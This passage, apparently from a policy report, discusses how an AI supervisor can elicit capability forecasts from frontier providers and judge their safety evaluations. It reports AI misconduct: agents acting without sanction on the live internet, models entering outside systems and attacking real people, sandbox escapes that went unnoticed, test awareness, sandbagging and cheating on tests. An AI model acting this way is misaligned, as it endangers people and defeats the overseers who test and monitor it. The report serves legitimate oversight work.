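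Rotating staff is a more direct remedy. The ECB appoints the heads of its joint supervisory teams for three to five years, expects them to rotate, and sends separate teams to carry out inspections. There is evidence that the choice of examiner matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared state and federal supervisors who examined the same American banks in turn, on a fixed schedule, and found that the federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. Since the banks were the same, the difference must lie mostly with the supervisors. The study found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the state supervisors' leniency. It pointed instead to concern for the local economy and differences in resources, neither of which would change with a new examiner from the same office.

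Rotation also loses expertise, which an office with 38 safety specialists can hardly spare. The office could change the lead official every two years but keep the technical specialist on a provider's team. It could also bring someone from another provider's team to every third meeting. That person would notice if the team accepted an excuse that had been rejected from another provider.

Written findings make it harder for an official to forget an awkward answer, and they let a successor continue the work. But the Fed had many written findings about Silicon Valley Bank, and they stayed confidential until after the bank failed. A legislature or an auditor can ask about overdue fixes only if it knows about them.

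The best argument for publishing aggregate results is that they can reveal common weaknesses without naming firms. The ECB published the results of its climate reviews without naming the banks, and readers could still see that nearly all of them had blind spots. An AI supervisor oversees fewer firms, which makes each one easier to identify. If it reports that four of five providers finished their tests before release, journalists will soon work out which one did not, and the providers may be less open next time. To reduce this risk, the supervisor could wait six months before publishing such a figure, or combine several questions into one count.

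Publishing figures about the supervisor's own work is less risky. An office can report 30 meetings, 22 serious findings and nine overdue repairs without naming anyone, and a member of parliament can then ask what it is doing about the overdue repairs.

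## Finding out which dangerous capabilities exist and how soon they will spread

Officials need to know which dangerous things a provider's models can already do, including unreleased models, and how soon anyone will be able to download a model that does the same. If they ask what the provider's next model will do, they can easily get only general talk about progress.

### Five questions about each model

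Signatories of the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; mass manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. For each risk, they must define **risk tiers**, which are measurable levels of capability. A hypothetical tier would be the ability to break into a small company's network without human help. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached, so there is always a next tier to forecast.

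For each risk, a supervisor can ask every provider the same five questions, once about its most capable released model and once about its most capable internal model:

1. What is the highest tier the model has reached?
2. When did anyone at the company first see it reach that tier, and in which test?
3. Which safeguards are in place today?
4. When do you expect to have a model that reaches the next tier?
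5. Has a competitor's release changed any of your safeguards?

Internal models belong on the list because employees may use one for months before its release, and a thief who copied it would have its capabilities straight away. An invented provider might give these answers to the first four questions on 1 March:

| Risk | Released model | Internal model | Internal tier first seen | Safeguards on the internal model | Next tier expected |
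|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | 14 October | Filters on requests, vetted staff only | August to January |
| Cyber offence | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | 9 February | 40 staff have access, no internet connection | October to March |
| Loss of control | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | 3 December | Staff review logs every day | September to June |
| Manipulation | Tier 1 | Not tested | | None | No estimate |

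The supervisor should call the provider about the cyber row the same day, because the provider has known for almost three weeks that its internal model can do something its released model can't. The supervisor should also follow up on the manipulation row, because a provider can't know which safeguards a model needs if it hasn't tested the model. Even the low tiers could be wrong if the tests behind them were unreliable.

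Most of these questions should not surprise the companies. For *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies for precedents to the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. A published policy does not prove that a company follows it, but a provider that has publicly described its tiers can hardly call questions about them unreasonable.

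### What frameworks and model reports must contain

Signatories must already give the AI Office two documents with answers to many of these questions. A framework covers the company's general approach to systemic risk, and a model report covers a particular model.

| Document | Main contents | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires, estimated dates for reaching higher tiers, who is responsible | Within five business days of the company's approving it. The company must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release |
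| Model report | Why the provider considers the risks acceptable, test results with at least five random samples from each relevant test, safeguards and their limits, plans for the next six months | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updated model report | New information and a list of changes | At least every six months for a provider's most capable models, and sooner if something seriously weakens the case that the risks are acceptable |

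A provider can skip a six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is no riskier than a model the provider has already assessed. Providers must also review their frameworks at least once a year.

The framework is a better source for forecasts than the model report, which has to describe the provider's plans for the next six months only in general terms. In the framework, for each risk with tiers, the provider has to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions. METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities of AI models, has published a template framework with a section for these estimates, headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" (METR, 2025).

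Neither document guarantees that supervisors will hear promptly about an internal model. The model report is not due until the model reaches the market. A jump in an internal model's capabilities can oblige the provider to reassess its framework, but the Code sets no fixed deadline for telling the AI Office that the model has reached a new tier. A supervisor could ask providers to agree to a deadline, for instance by promising to send a two-line notice within five working days of first seeing the result.

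### Pooled forecasts

Estimates from different frameworks are hard to compare because each provider defines its own tiers, so one company's third tier may be equivalent to another's second. Martino Lena notes that providers still partly decide for themselves what "frontier" means.

The Signatory Taskforce discussed a possible remedy in March 2026. All providers would answer the same questions, perhaps twice a year, and their answers would be pooled anonymously. The Code already lets providers use such aggregate forecasts in their own estimates. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the exercise has begun. CADE's summary of the Taskforce's July meeting mentions current initiatives under the Code but no forecasts.

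Providers may answer more frankly if their rivals can't learn their launch plans. But a pool can hide what the supervisor most needs to know. Suppose five providers estimate the probability that they will have a model above a certain cyber level within six months, and answer 5, 10, 10, 15 and 90 percent. The average is 26 percent, which suggests there is no hurry. The supervisor, though, wants to know whether any provider will get there, and the last answer alone makes that at least 90 percent likely. If the five outcomes are independent, the probability is

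1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.10) ≈ 93 percent.

A pooled forecast also hides which provider the AI Office should call. The Office already receives each signatory's own timelines, unredacted, in its framework, so it has little reason to accept less in a forecasting exercise. It could collect named answers and show the providers only the pooled forecast. It should collect the answers before anyone sees that forecast, because a provider that has seen it may move its estimate towards the average.

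Providers have reasons to slant their answers. A company that gives an early date for a dangerous tier invites questions about safeguards it hasn't built yet, while a late date gives it more time to build them. A company that is raising money may prefer to sound further ahead than it is. Others will give a range so wide that it can't be wrong.

Scoring the forecasts later makes this less attractive. A common method is the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The provider that answered 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it reaches the level in time and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so a provider that averages above 0.25 over many questions has added no useful information.

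To score forecasts fairly, the supervisor has to decide in advance which test will settle each question. A provider could still make a false forecast look right by hiding an internal model that contradicts it. Once the supervisor can demand documents, it should check the scores against the dates in the provider's test records. Five providers forecasting four risks twice a year would produce 40 forecasts annually. These would provide less evidence than 40 independent forecasts, because one advance in training methods could make all the providers' estimates too late.

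Supervisors should score public forecasters too. In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and two models then substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Capabilities that double every eight months grow slightly less than threefold in a year, while those that double every 4.7 months grow almost sixfold, so a supervisor that had planned its year around the November estimate would have been badly behind by spring.

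### What public institutes can find out for themselves

Supervisors don't have to rely on providers for everything. Anyone can test an **open model**, one whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are free to download. Public institutes can also test closed models through the provider's ordinary paid service or by special arrangement.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI also tested them in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated network, it got only as far as a closed model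 released almost seven months earlier. For open models from most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

A supervisor can use both figures, because criminals who want help with one step of an attack will get it from open models sooner than those who want the whole attack done for them. AISI is more confident in the short-task result because it has many short tasks but only a few simulated networks. It also thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

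A model's safeguards matter as much as its capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. Once a developer releases an open model with a dangerous capability, it can no longer withdraw the model or monitor how people use it.

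*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) described cybersecurity testing as quite mature, but testing for manipulation and loss of control as still at an early stage. A supervisor will therefore probably know most about cyber risk, and should not take a lack of findings on other risks as a sign that those risks are low.

Vanschoren, an outside expert writing for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed classifying models by two triggers, their general capabilities and their results on safety tests. Every model would first go through a cheap screen of general capability, with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models would go on to costly tests for specific risks only if they scored high enough on general capability, showed warning signs or were meant for a sensitive field such as medicine.

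This would suit an office with few testers, but a model with modest general ability and unusual hacking skill could pass the screen without anyone testing that skill. Adding about ten short cyber and biology tasks to the first stage would take little effort and would catch some of these models. Vanschoren also suggested that authorities review capability and safety tests every six months, since the tests soon become outdated as models improve.

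The AI Office had some practice at testing AI capabilities before the grace period began. In July 2025, an international network of public AI institutes published its third joint testing exercise, which covered AI agents' cyber skills and their tendency to leak sensitive data or assist fraud. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests. AISI lists Singapore, Japan, Kenya and South Korea among the participants. The exercise concentrated on how to test, because small changes in a test's design can significantly change the result. It helped institutes produce comparable results, but a supervisor can't use it as a list of dangerous models. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network has since taken a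 new name that puts measurement and evaluation first.

Public testing also carries risk. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 disclosed that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber test.

Someone also has to keep track of these results. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in July 2025 that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. Their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, recommends a foresight unit of people with a strong technical record. Even one such person could rerun the same tests on each leading open model and update the figure for the gap.

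### How much warning a supervisor gets

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for cyber defenders. The sooner a provider reports a capability, the more of that time a supervisor can use.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap for cyber at 6–7 months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood that much earlier. Suppose a provider first sees a new hacking capability in an internal model in month 0 and releases the model in month 2. If open models catch up 6–7 months after the release, they will have the capability in month 8 or 9. A supervisor that hears in month 0 has 8–9 months' warning, while one that hears at release has 6–7. In general,

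warning = month of release + gap − month of notice.

The table adds the four-month gap at the low end of AISI's range and a full model report that arrives 15 business days (about 0.7 months) after release.

| Open models catch up | Notice in month 0 | Notice at release, in month 2 | Full report 15 business days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months after release | 6 months | 4 months | 3.3 months |
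| 6 months after release | 8 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| 7 months after release | 9 months | 7 months | 6.3 months |

Suppose the supervisor needs two months to test the model and one to warn hospitals, banks and power companies, which then need three months to strengthen their systems. If the supervisor is notified in month 0, these organisations finish in time in every row, though only just in the first. If it is notified at release, they finish two months late when the gap is four months. The Code's interim report would partly make up for the delay in the last column, because the provider still has to explain at once why it considers the risks acceptable.

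In this example, early notice adds two months whatever the gap, because the provider kept the model in house for that long. Early notice is therefore most useful for models that stay internal for a long time. A supervisor can ask providers to report sooner, but it can't shorten the time open developers need to catch up.

The gap is an estimate, and AISI warned that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in April 2026. Other closed providers may also catch up before open ones do, or someone may steal the model. The supervisor should not expect signatories' pooled forecasts to supply the missing months either, because the European Commission's list of signatories does not include Z.ai or DeepSeek, whose open models AISI tested. The supervisor has to track those developers through its own tests and public sources.

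Defenders may also have less time than the number of months suggests. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A company that takes three months to install a fix would need to change its whole routine, so it has good reason to start early.

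### What earlier notice of Claude Mythos Preview would have changed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two thirds of the way through the EU's grace period. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how the company limited the model to a few major technology companies because of its hacking skills. This programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to secure important software before others had similar tools.

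Officials in several countries then met banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules on the release of new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that governments and major companies around the world were trying to get access to Mythos and similar models. In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for urgent action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted this as a sign that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such capabilities from criminals.

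With two months' private notice, officials could have held the meetings with banks in February and arranged access for public testers before the announcement. Whether this would have made anyone safer depends on what was new about the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding flaws in software from writing **exploits**, the code that takes advantage of those flaws.

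Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits than earlier models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into an index and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3–13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found an improvement, especially in attacks with many steps. Early notice of this skill would have given companies a reason to install security fixes faster.

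The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in computing credits, so the rise may be partly due to the organisations spending far more on the search. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models were already good at this work, so a government could have urged software makers to start searching before it had heard of Mythos.

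An early notice might also have misled officials. Epoch AI notes that an early internal version nearly matched the cyber skill of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was only two or three months ahead of the trend. A supervisor told only about that version would have expected a modest advance. Providers should therefore report again whenever a later version does much better, and specify which skill has improved.

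Supervisors could also overreact. Insurance Journal reported that, a month after the release, some people in cybersecurity considered the broader alarm overblown. That is a reason to give notice privately and test the model before warning the public. It is a weaker reason to oppose early notice, which gives supervisors more time to check whether the alarm is justified.

The model report is due when a provider places a model on the market, but a provider might argue that a limited release like Anthropic's, to a few partners, doesn't count. A supervisor should publish its position on this at the start of a grace period, before a provider has a particular model to argue about.

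### Recording the use of marginal-risk clauses

Providers' forecasts and safeguards also depend on what their competitors do. The marginal-risk clauses that the AI Office raised with signatories in July 2026 let a provider relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model without them.

The reasoning has some merit. If anyone can download a model with the same hacking capabilities, a provider that blocks its own customers from using them may protect nobody and hinder legitimate security work. Similarly, the Code's security commitment, which protects models against theft, does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

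But models that look "similar" on one test can be further apart on another. GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on AISI's short tasks and almost seven months behind in the simulated network. A provider that looked only at short tasks could conclude that an open model had caught up, drop the safeguards on its own model and give attackers one that is much better at carrying out a whole attack. A second unsafe model can also increase the harm if it is cheaper or easier to use.

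The supervisor should therefore ask for a short record each time a provider uses its clause or seriously considers doing so:

- the competitor's model and its release date
- the test on which the provider compared the two models, with both scores
- the safeguard the provider relaxed, and for which users
- who approved the change, and when they will review it

Officials can use these records to trace a provider's reason for relaxing a filter back to its source. Provider A may have relaxed its filter because provider B did, and B may have done so because of an open model that neither company had tested properly. The supervisor can then test the open model and tell both providers the result. It can also check the review dates. If B restored its filter in July, A needs a new reason for keeping its own relaxed in September.

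## Checking whether safety evaluations can be trusted

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can mean that the model can't do the task, or that the test was too weak to show that it can. During the EU's grace period, the AI Office received many such scores in model reports and had no power to rerun the tests. A supervisor needs to know how the provider obtained a score to judge how far to trust it.

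### A score sheet

A useful test covers the steps an attacker would have to take to cause harm. A virology quiz measures knowledge, but an attacker also has to plan experiments and recover from mistakes. Models can also pass a safety test because they are incompetent. In the joint exercise that public AI institutes published in July 2025, two models resisted malicious instructions hidden in files better in Farsi than in English. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Canadian testers suspected the models were just worse at following instructions in Farsi. The testers expected safety in Farsi to decline as the models improved.

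Elicitation matters because an attacker may try harder than the tester did. The supervisor should ask which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and whether its safeguards were off. If the model refused the task, the test measured its safeguards and provides little evidence of what it could do without them.

A safety evaluation's independence depends on who the tester is and what terms it works under. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on the danger that the company's models might act against its intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from the company's report and that Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. But METR did not have the tests, so it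 could check only the company's reasoning. METR expects different terms in future.

The sheet below covers these properties along with sample size, repeatability and test awareness (whether the model behaves differently when a task looks like a test). The last row covers whether the provider decided in advance what would count as a dangerous result.

| Property | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
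| Pathway to harm | General knowledge only | Some steps, or a harmless stand-in | The hardest steps, chosen with experts in the field |
| Elicitation | Ordinary product with safeguards on | Safeguards off, or skilled users | Both, with good tools and evidence that more effort adds little |
| Sample size | Not stated | Stated | Stated, with a margin of error small enough for the decision |
| Independence | Provider only | Outsiders took part on the provider's terms | Outsiders chose the tests and could publish freely |
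| Repeatability | Nobody else could rerun it | The provider has used the same method more than once | An outside tester got a similar result |
| Test awareness | Not examined | Provider reports how often the model suspected a test | Provider also shows whether suspicion changed the result |
| Decision rule | None | Described in words | A specific result, set before testing |

Supervisors should look first at the lowest-scoring rows instead of adding up the points, because a test of the wrong skill isn't useful even if the provider ran it 10,000 times.

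### The sheet applied to Claude Mythos 5.2

In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes enough of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, to try the sheet on the card's biology exercise. The exercise helped Anthropic decide whether the model had reached a threshold it calls CB-2. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as the point at which a model can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

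Participants used the model in two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Most reported that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

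Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have changed that conclusion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) finds that the card reports how common test awareness was in behavioural audits but gives little or no estimate of its effect.

| Property | Evidence | Score | What to ask next |
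|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway to harm | Written reports on what look like harmless stand-ins | 1 | Could a laboratory carry out the best report? |
| Elicitation | Experts took part, but teams had trouble with the product and its tools | 1 | How much better would they do with tools that worked? |
| Sample size | 16 participants per scenario | 1 | How many separate reports did they write? |
| Independence | Anthropic decided whether the model crossed the threshold | Open | Who chose the graders? |
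| Repeatability | Estimates for two models | 1 | Would a second panel of graders agree? |
| Test awareness | Frequency in other tests, little on its effect | 1 | Did the model hold back on the biology tasks? |
| Decision rule | No clear number | 0 | What result would have triggered CB-2? |

An official with the full model report might raise some of these scores. The zero is the most useful score, because Anthropic could answer that question in one paragraph before it tests its next model.

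A numerical threshold doesn't end the argument, but it gives both sides something specific to argue about. For AI research, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to a threshold of a sustained doubling in the pace of development caused by AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Mowshowitz thinks the company should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold. The estimate is so close to 2, and so uncertain, that either side could be right, but a supervisor would know to ask for a better measurement.

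### Reporting standards and reviews of published evaluations

Supervisors can take some of their questions from STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and included a three-page template. The first version covers chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain, among other things, which threat a test represents, how they elicited the model's abilities and how they interpreted the result. Because STREAM is a standard for reporting, a company could follow it perfectly while describing a poor test. That would still be progress, because readers could see that the test was poor.

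Reviewers have found large gaps in published evaluations. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that they mostly did not support the companies' claims of safety. The results often looked strong, and the companies usually did not explain why they showed that the model was not dangerous. Mowshowitz made much the same complaint 17 months later. Stein-Perlman is a critic of the companies, but readers can check the complaint against the reports.

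The problem goes beyond companies. Later in 2025 a team led from Oxford reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading research conferences and found that only about 16 percent used statistical methods to compare models. Vanschoren also warns that many safety tests contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. A supervisor that requires sample sizes and margins of error is asking for more than many researchers provide, so it should send its template early enough for providers to plan their tests around it.

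### What a clean result proves

Suppose a provider sends a model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses every one. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so the supervisor can be 95 percent confident that the model fails less than about 1 percent of the time on requests like these. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit.

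If a failure occurs once in 1,000 requests, the probability that this test of 300 requests would miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. If users made a million such requests a day, the model would fail about 1,000 times daily.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 98% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
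| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

These figures flatter many real tests, because the trials are rarely independent. A provider may have written 30 requests and tried each one ten times. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of tries per request and *ρ* measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the plausible failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. A clean result gives no way to estimate *ρ*, since every outcome is the same. A cautious supervisor would count only the 30 different requests, which leaves a rate of almost 10 percent.

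The grader can also miss failures. In the French part of the joint exercise, AI judges disagreed with human annotators on 10 to 34 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the type of risk. If a judge misses one failure in five, the 1 percent limit rises to 1.25 percent. That correction is small unless the judge misses the same kind of failure every time.

In a capability test, a clean result means that the model never completed the dangerous task, but a broken test will usually produce the same result. Seah and colleagues report that the two models in the cyber tests ran into faults in their virtual computers, such as missing files, on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test so that it was impossible to solve. Providers can guard against such problems by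 first having a person, or a model with known skills, complete each task in the same environment.

Searches of test records can also miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests had found three cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. The company noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth case among them. A supervisor's request for records may likewise lead a company to discover missed incidents before the supervisor has read anything.

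### When the model suspects a test

All of this arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), about UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

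A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring whether it acts, using readings of the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of transcripts, an AI judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, that figure doesn't show whether awareness made those choices better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

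Suppose a model passes 300 alignment tests but suspects a test in 96 percent of them. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the other 12 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. Twelve clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 percent in those conditions. The true rate could also be close to zero, because the model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

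Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but bad behaviour keeps most of its value as evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that had attacked real people during a cyber test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A provider that dismisses a bad result because "the model knew it was a test" should have to show that this caused the behaviour.

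One way to check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test is to run each test twice, once as written and once with the details that give it away replaced by material from ordinary use. Comparing runs in which the model voiced suspicion with runs in which it did not is less reliable, because the more artificial tasks may also be harder. The provider can also check what the model does after release. None of these methods is foolproof, and models may hide more as they improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving models are weakening. For instance, without writing out its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best.

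The same research shows why a supervisor should ask which runs a percentage includes. In the weakest simulated sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the model), 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm. AISI excluded from that figure the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent. A model report should give both figures, because the higher one is better for judging the model's ability to escape unnoticed and the lower one for judging how often it would do so when asked.

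### Giving several testers the same model

Chemistry laboratories check each other through inter-laboratory comparisons. An organiser sends them all the same sample, they measure it without seeing each other's results, and the organiser studies how much the results vary. An AI supervisor can do the same by giving several testers the same fixed version of a model. Each tester should run the test more than once, so that the supervisor can separate variation within one tester's results from differences between testers.

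In an invented example, five testers give a model the same 100 hacking tasks. Four report that it solved 29, 31, 33 and 34, and the fifth reports 58. With 100 tasks, chance can move a score by about nine points in either direction, so the first four scores are consistent with each other, but the fifth needs an explanation.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, the fifth tester may have scored higher because it is the best at elicitation, whereas a chemist would suspect the fifth laboratory of an error. A determined attacker could be just as good at elicitation. The supervisor should ask the fifth tester to share its tools and instructions with the other four. If their scores rise to the fifties, they had underestimated the model, and the supervisor should act on the score of 58. If their scores don't rise, someone should check the fifth tester's transcripts for leaked answers or cheating.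 AISI has caught models cheating in tests often enough to build a monitor for it, and treats the number of cases the monitor finds as a minimum.

Public institutes have practised parts of this. In their first joint exercise, in 2024, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes documented their methods, ran tests on two software platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. In the cyber part of the third exercise, Britain's institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on 119 tasks. They agreed on a common set-up, then each varied different settings. The design was good for studying the settings, but it could not show how far the three would have diverged if they had worked separately.

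Small design changes had less effect on the cyber results than the European Commission's remark about them might suggest. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the computing allowance barely improved results. The choice of task set had by far the largest effect. More randomness in the answers hurt one model and not the other, but the report is inconsistent about which one, with its analysis and closing recommendations giving different answers. The margins of error were wide, so some of these settings may matter more than the exercise could detect, and Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may respond differently.

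Results often changed when a model repeated the same task. On the easier of the two task sets, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and the other model did so for 39. A provider that ran each task once could have reported either success or failure on about half the set. Uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts per task is a reasonable minimum for supervisors to ask for.

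The institutes' figures did not always match, even when they used the same data. One model's overall pass rate in English is 57.1 percent in the Canadian chapter and 60 percent in the French chapter. The gap may only reflect which tasks each team counted. A supervisor organising a comparison should decide which tasks count before anyone starts.

In a first comparison during a grace period, three testers could evaluate the same open model. That would be enough to show whether the local institutes can reproduce each other's results. If they can't, they are not ready to challenge a provider's results.

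### What the EU can demand and what it could have requested

Since August 2026 the AI Office has had much stronger means of checking a provider's tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted 13 days before the powers began, spells out what access to a model can include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the computers that host it
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs
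- any level of access that the provider's own employees have

The Commission can set a deadline and minimum speeds, and the provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the provider could learn the test questions and adjust its model to them.

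Supervisors would often need more than the ordinary interface to check whether an evaluation can be trusted. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR described as "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. Uuk also asks the Commission to state that it can test versions of a model without safeguards. The final article on access doesn't mention these versions, but employees often use them, so employee-level access should cover them.

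The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, choosing them from an open call, a standing list or the AI Act's Scientific Panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk criticised the look-back period in the draft because Europe's medicines agency looks back three years and its food safety agency five. The final text added declarations of interest and a way to dismiss experts who lose their independence, as Uuk had requested, but not the 12-month ban on joining a provider afterwards.

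The rules are loose partly because few people can do this work. Even Uuk suggested letting people come straight from AI companies until August 2028. The Commission could pair an expert who recently left the industry with one who never worked in it, and not let the first work on their former employer's models.

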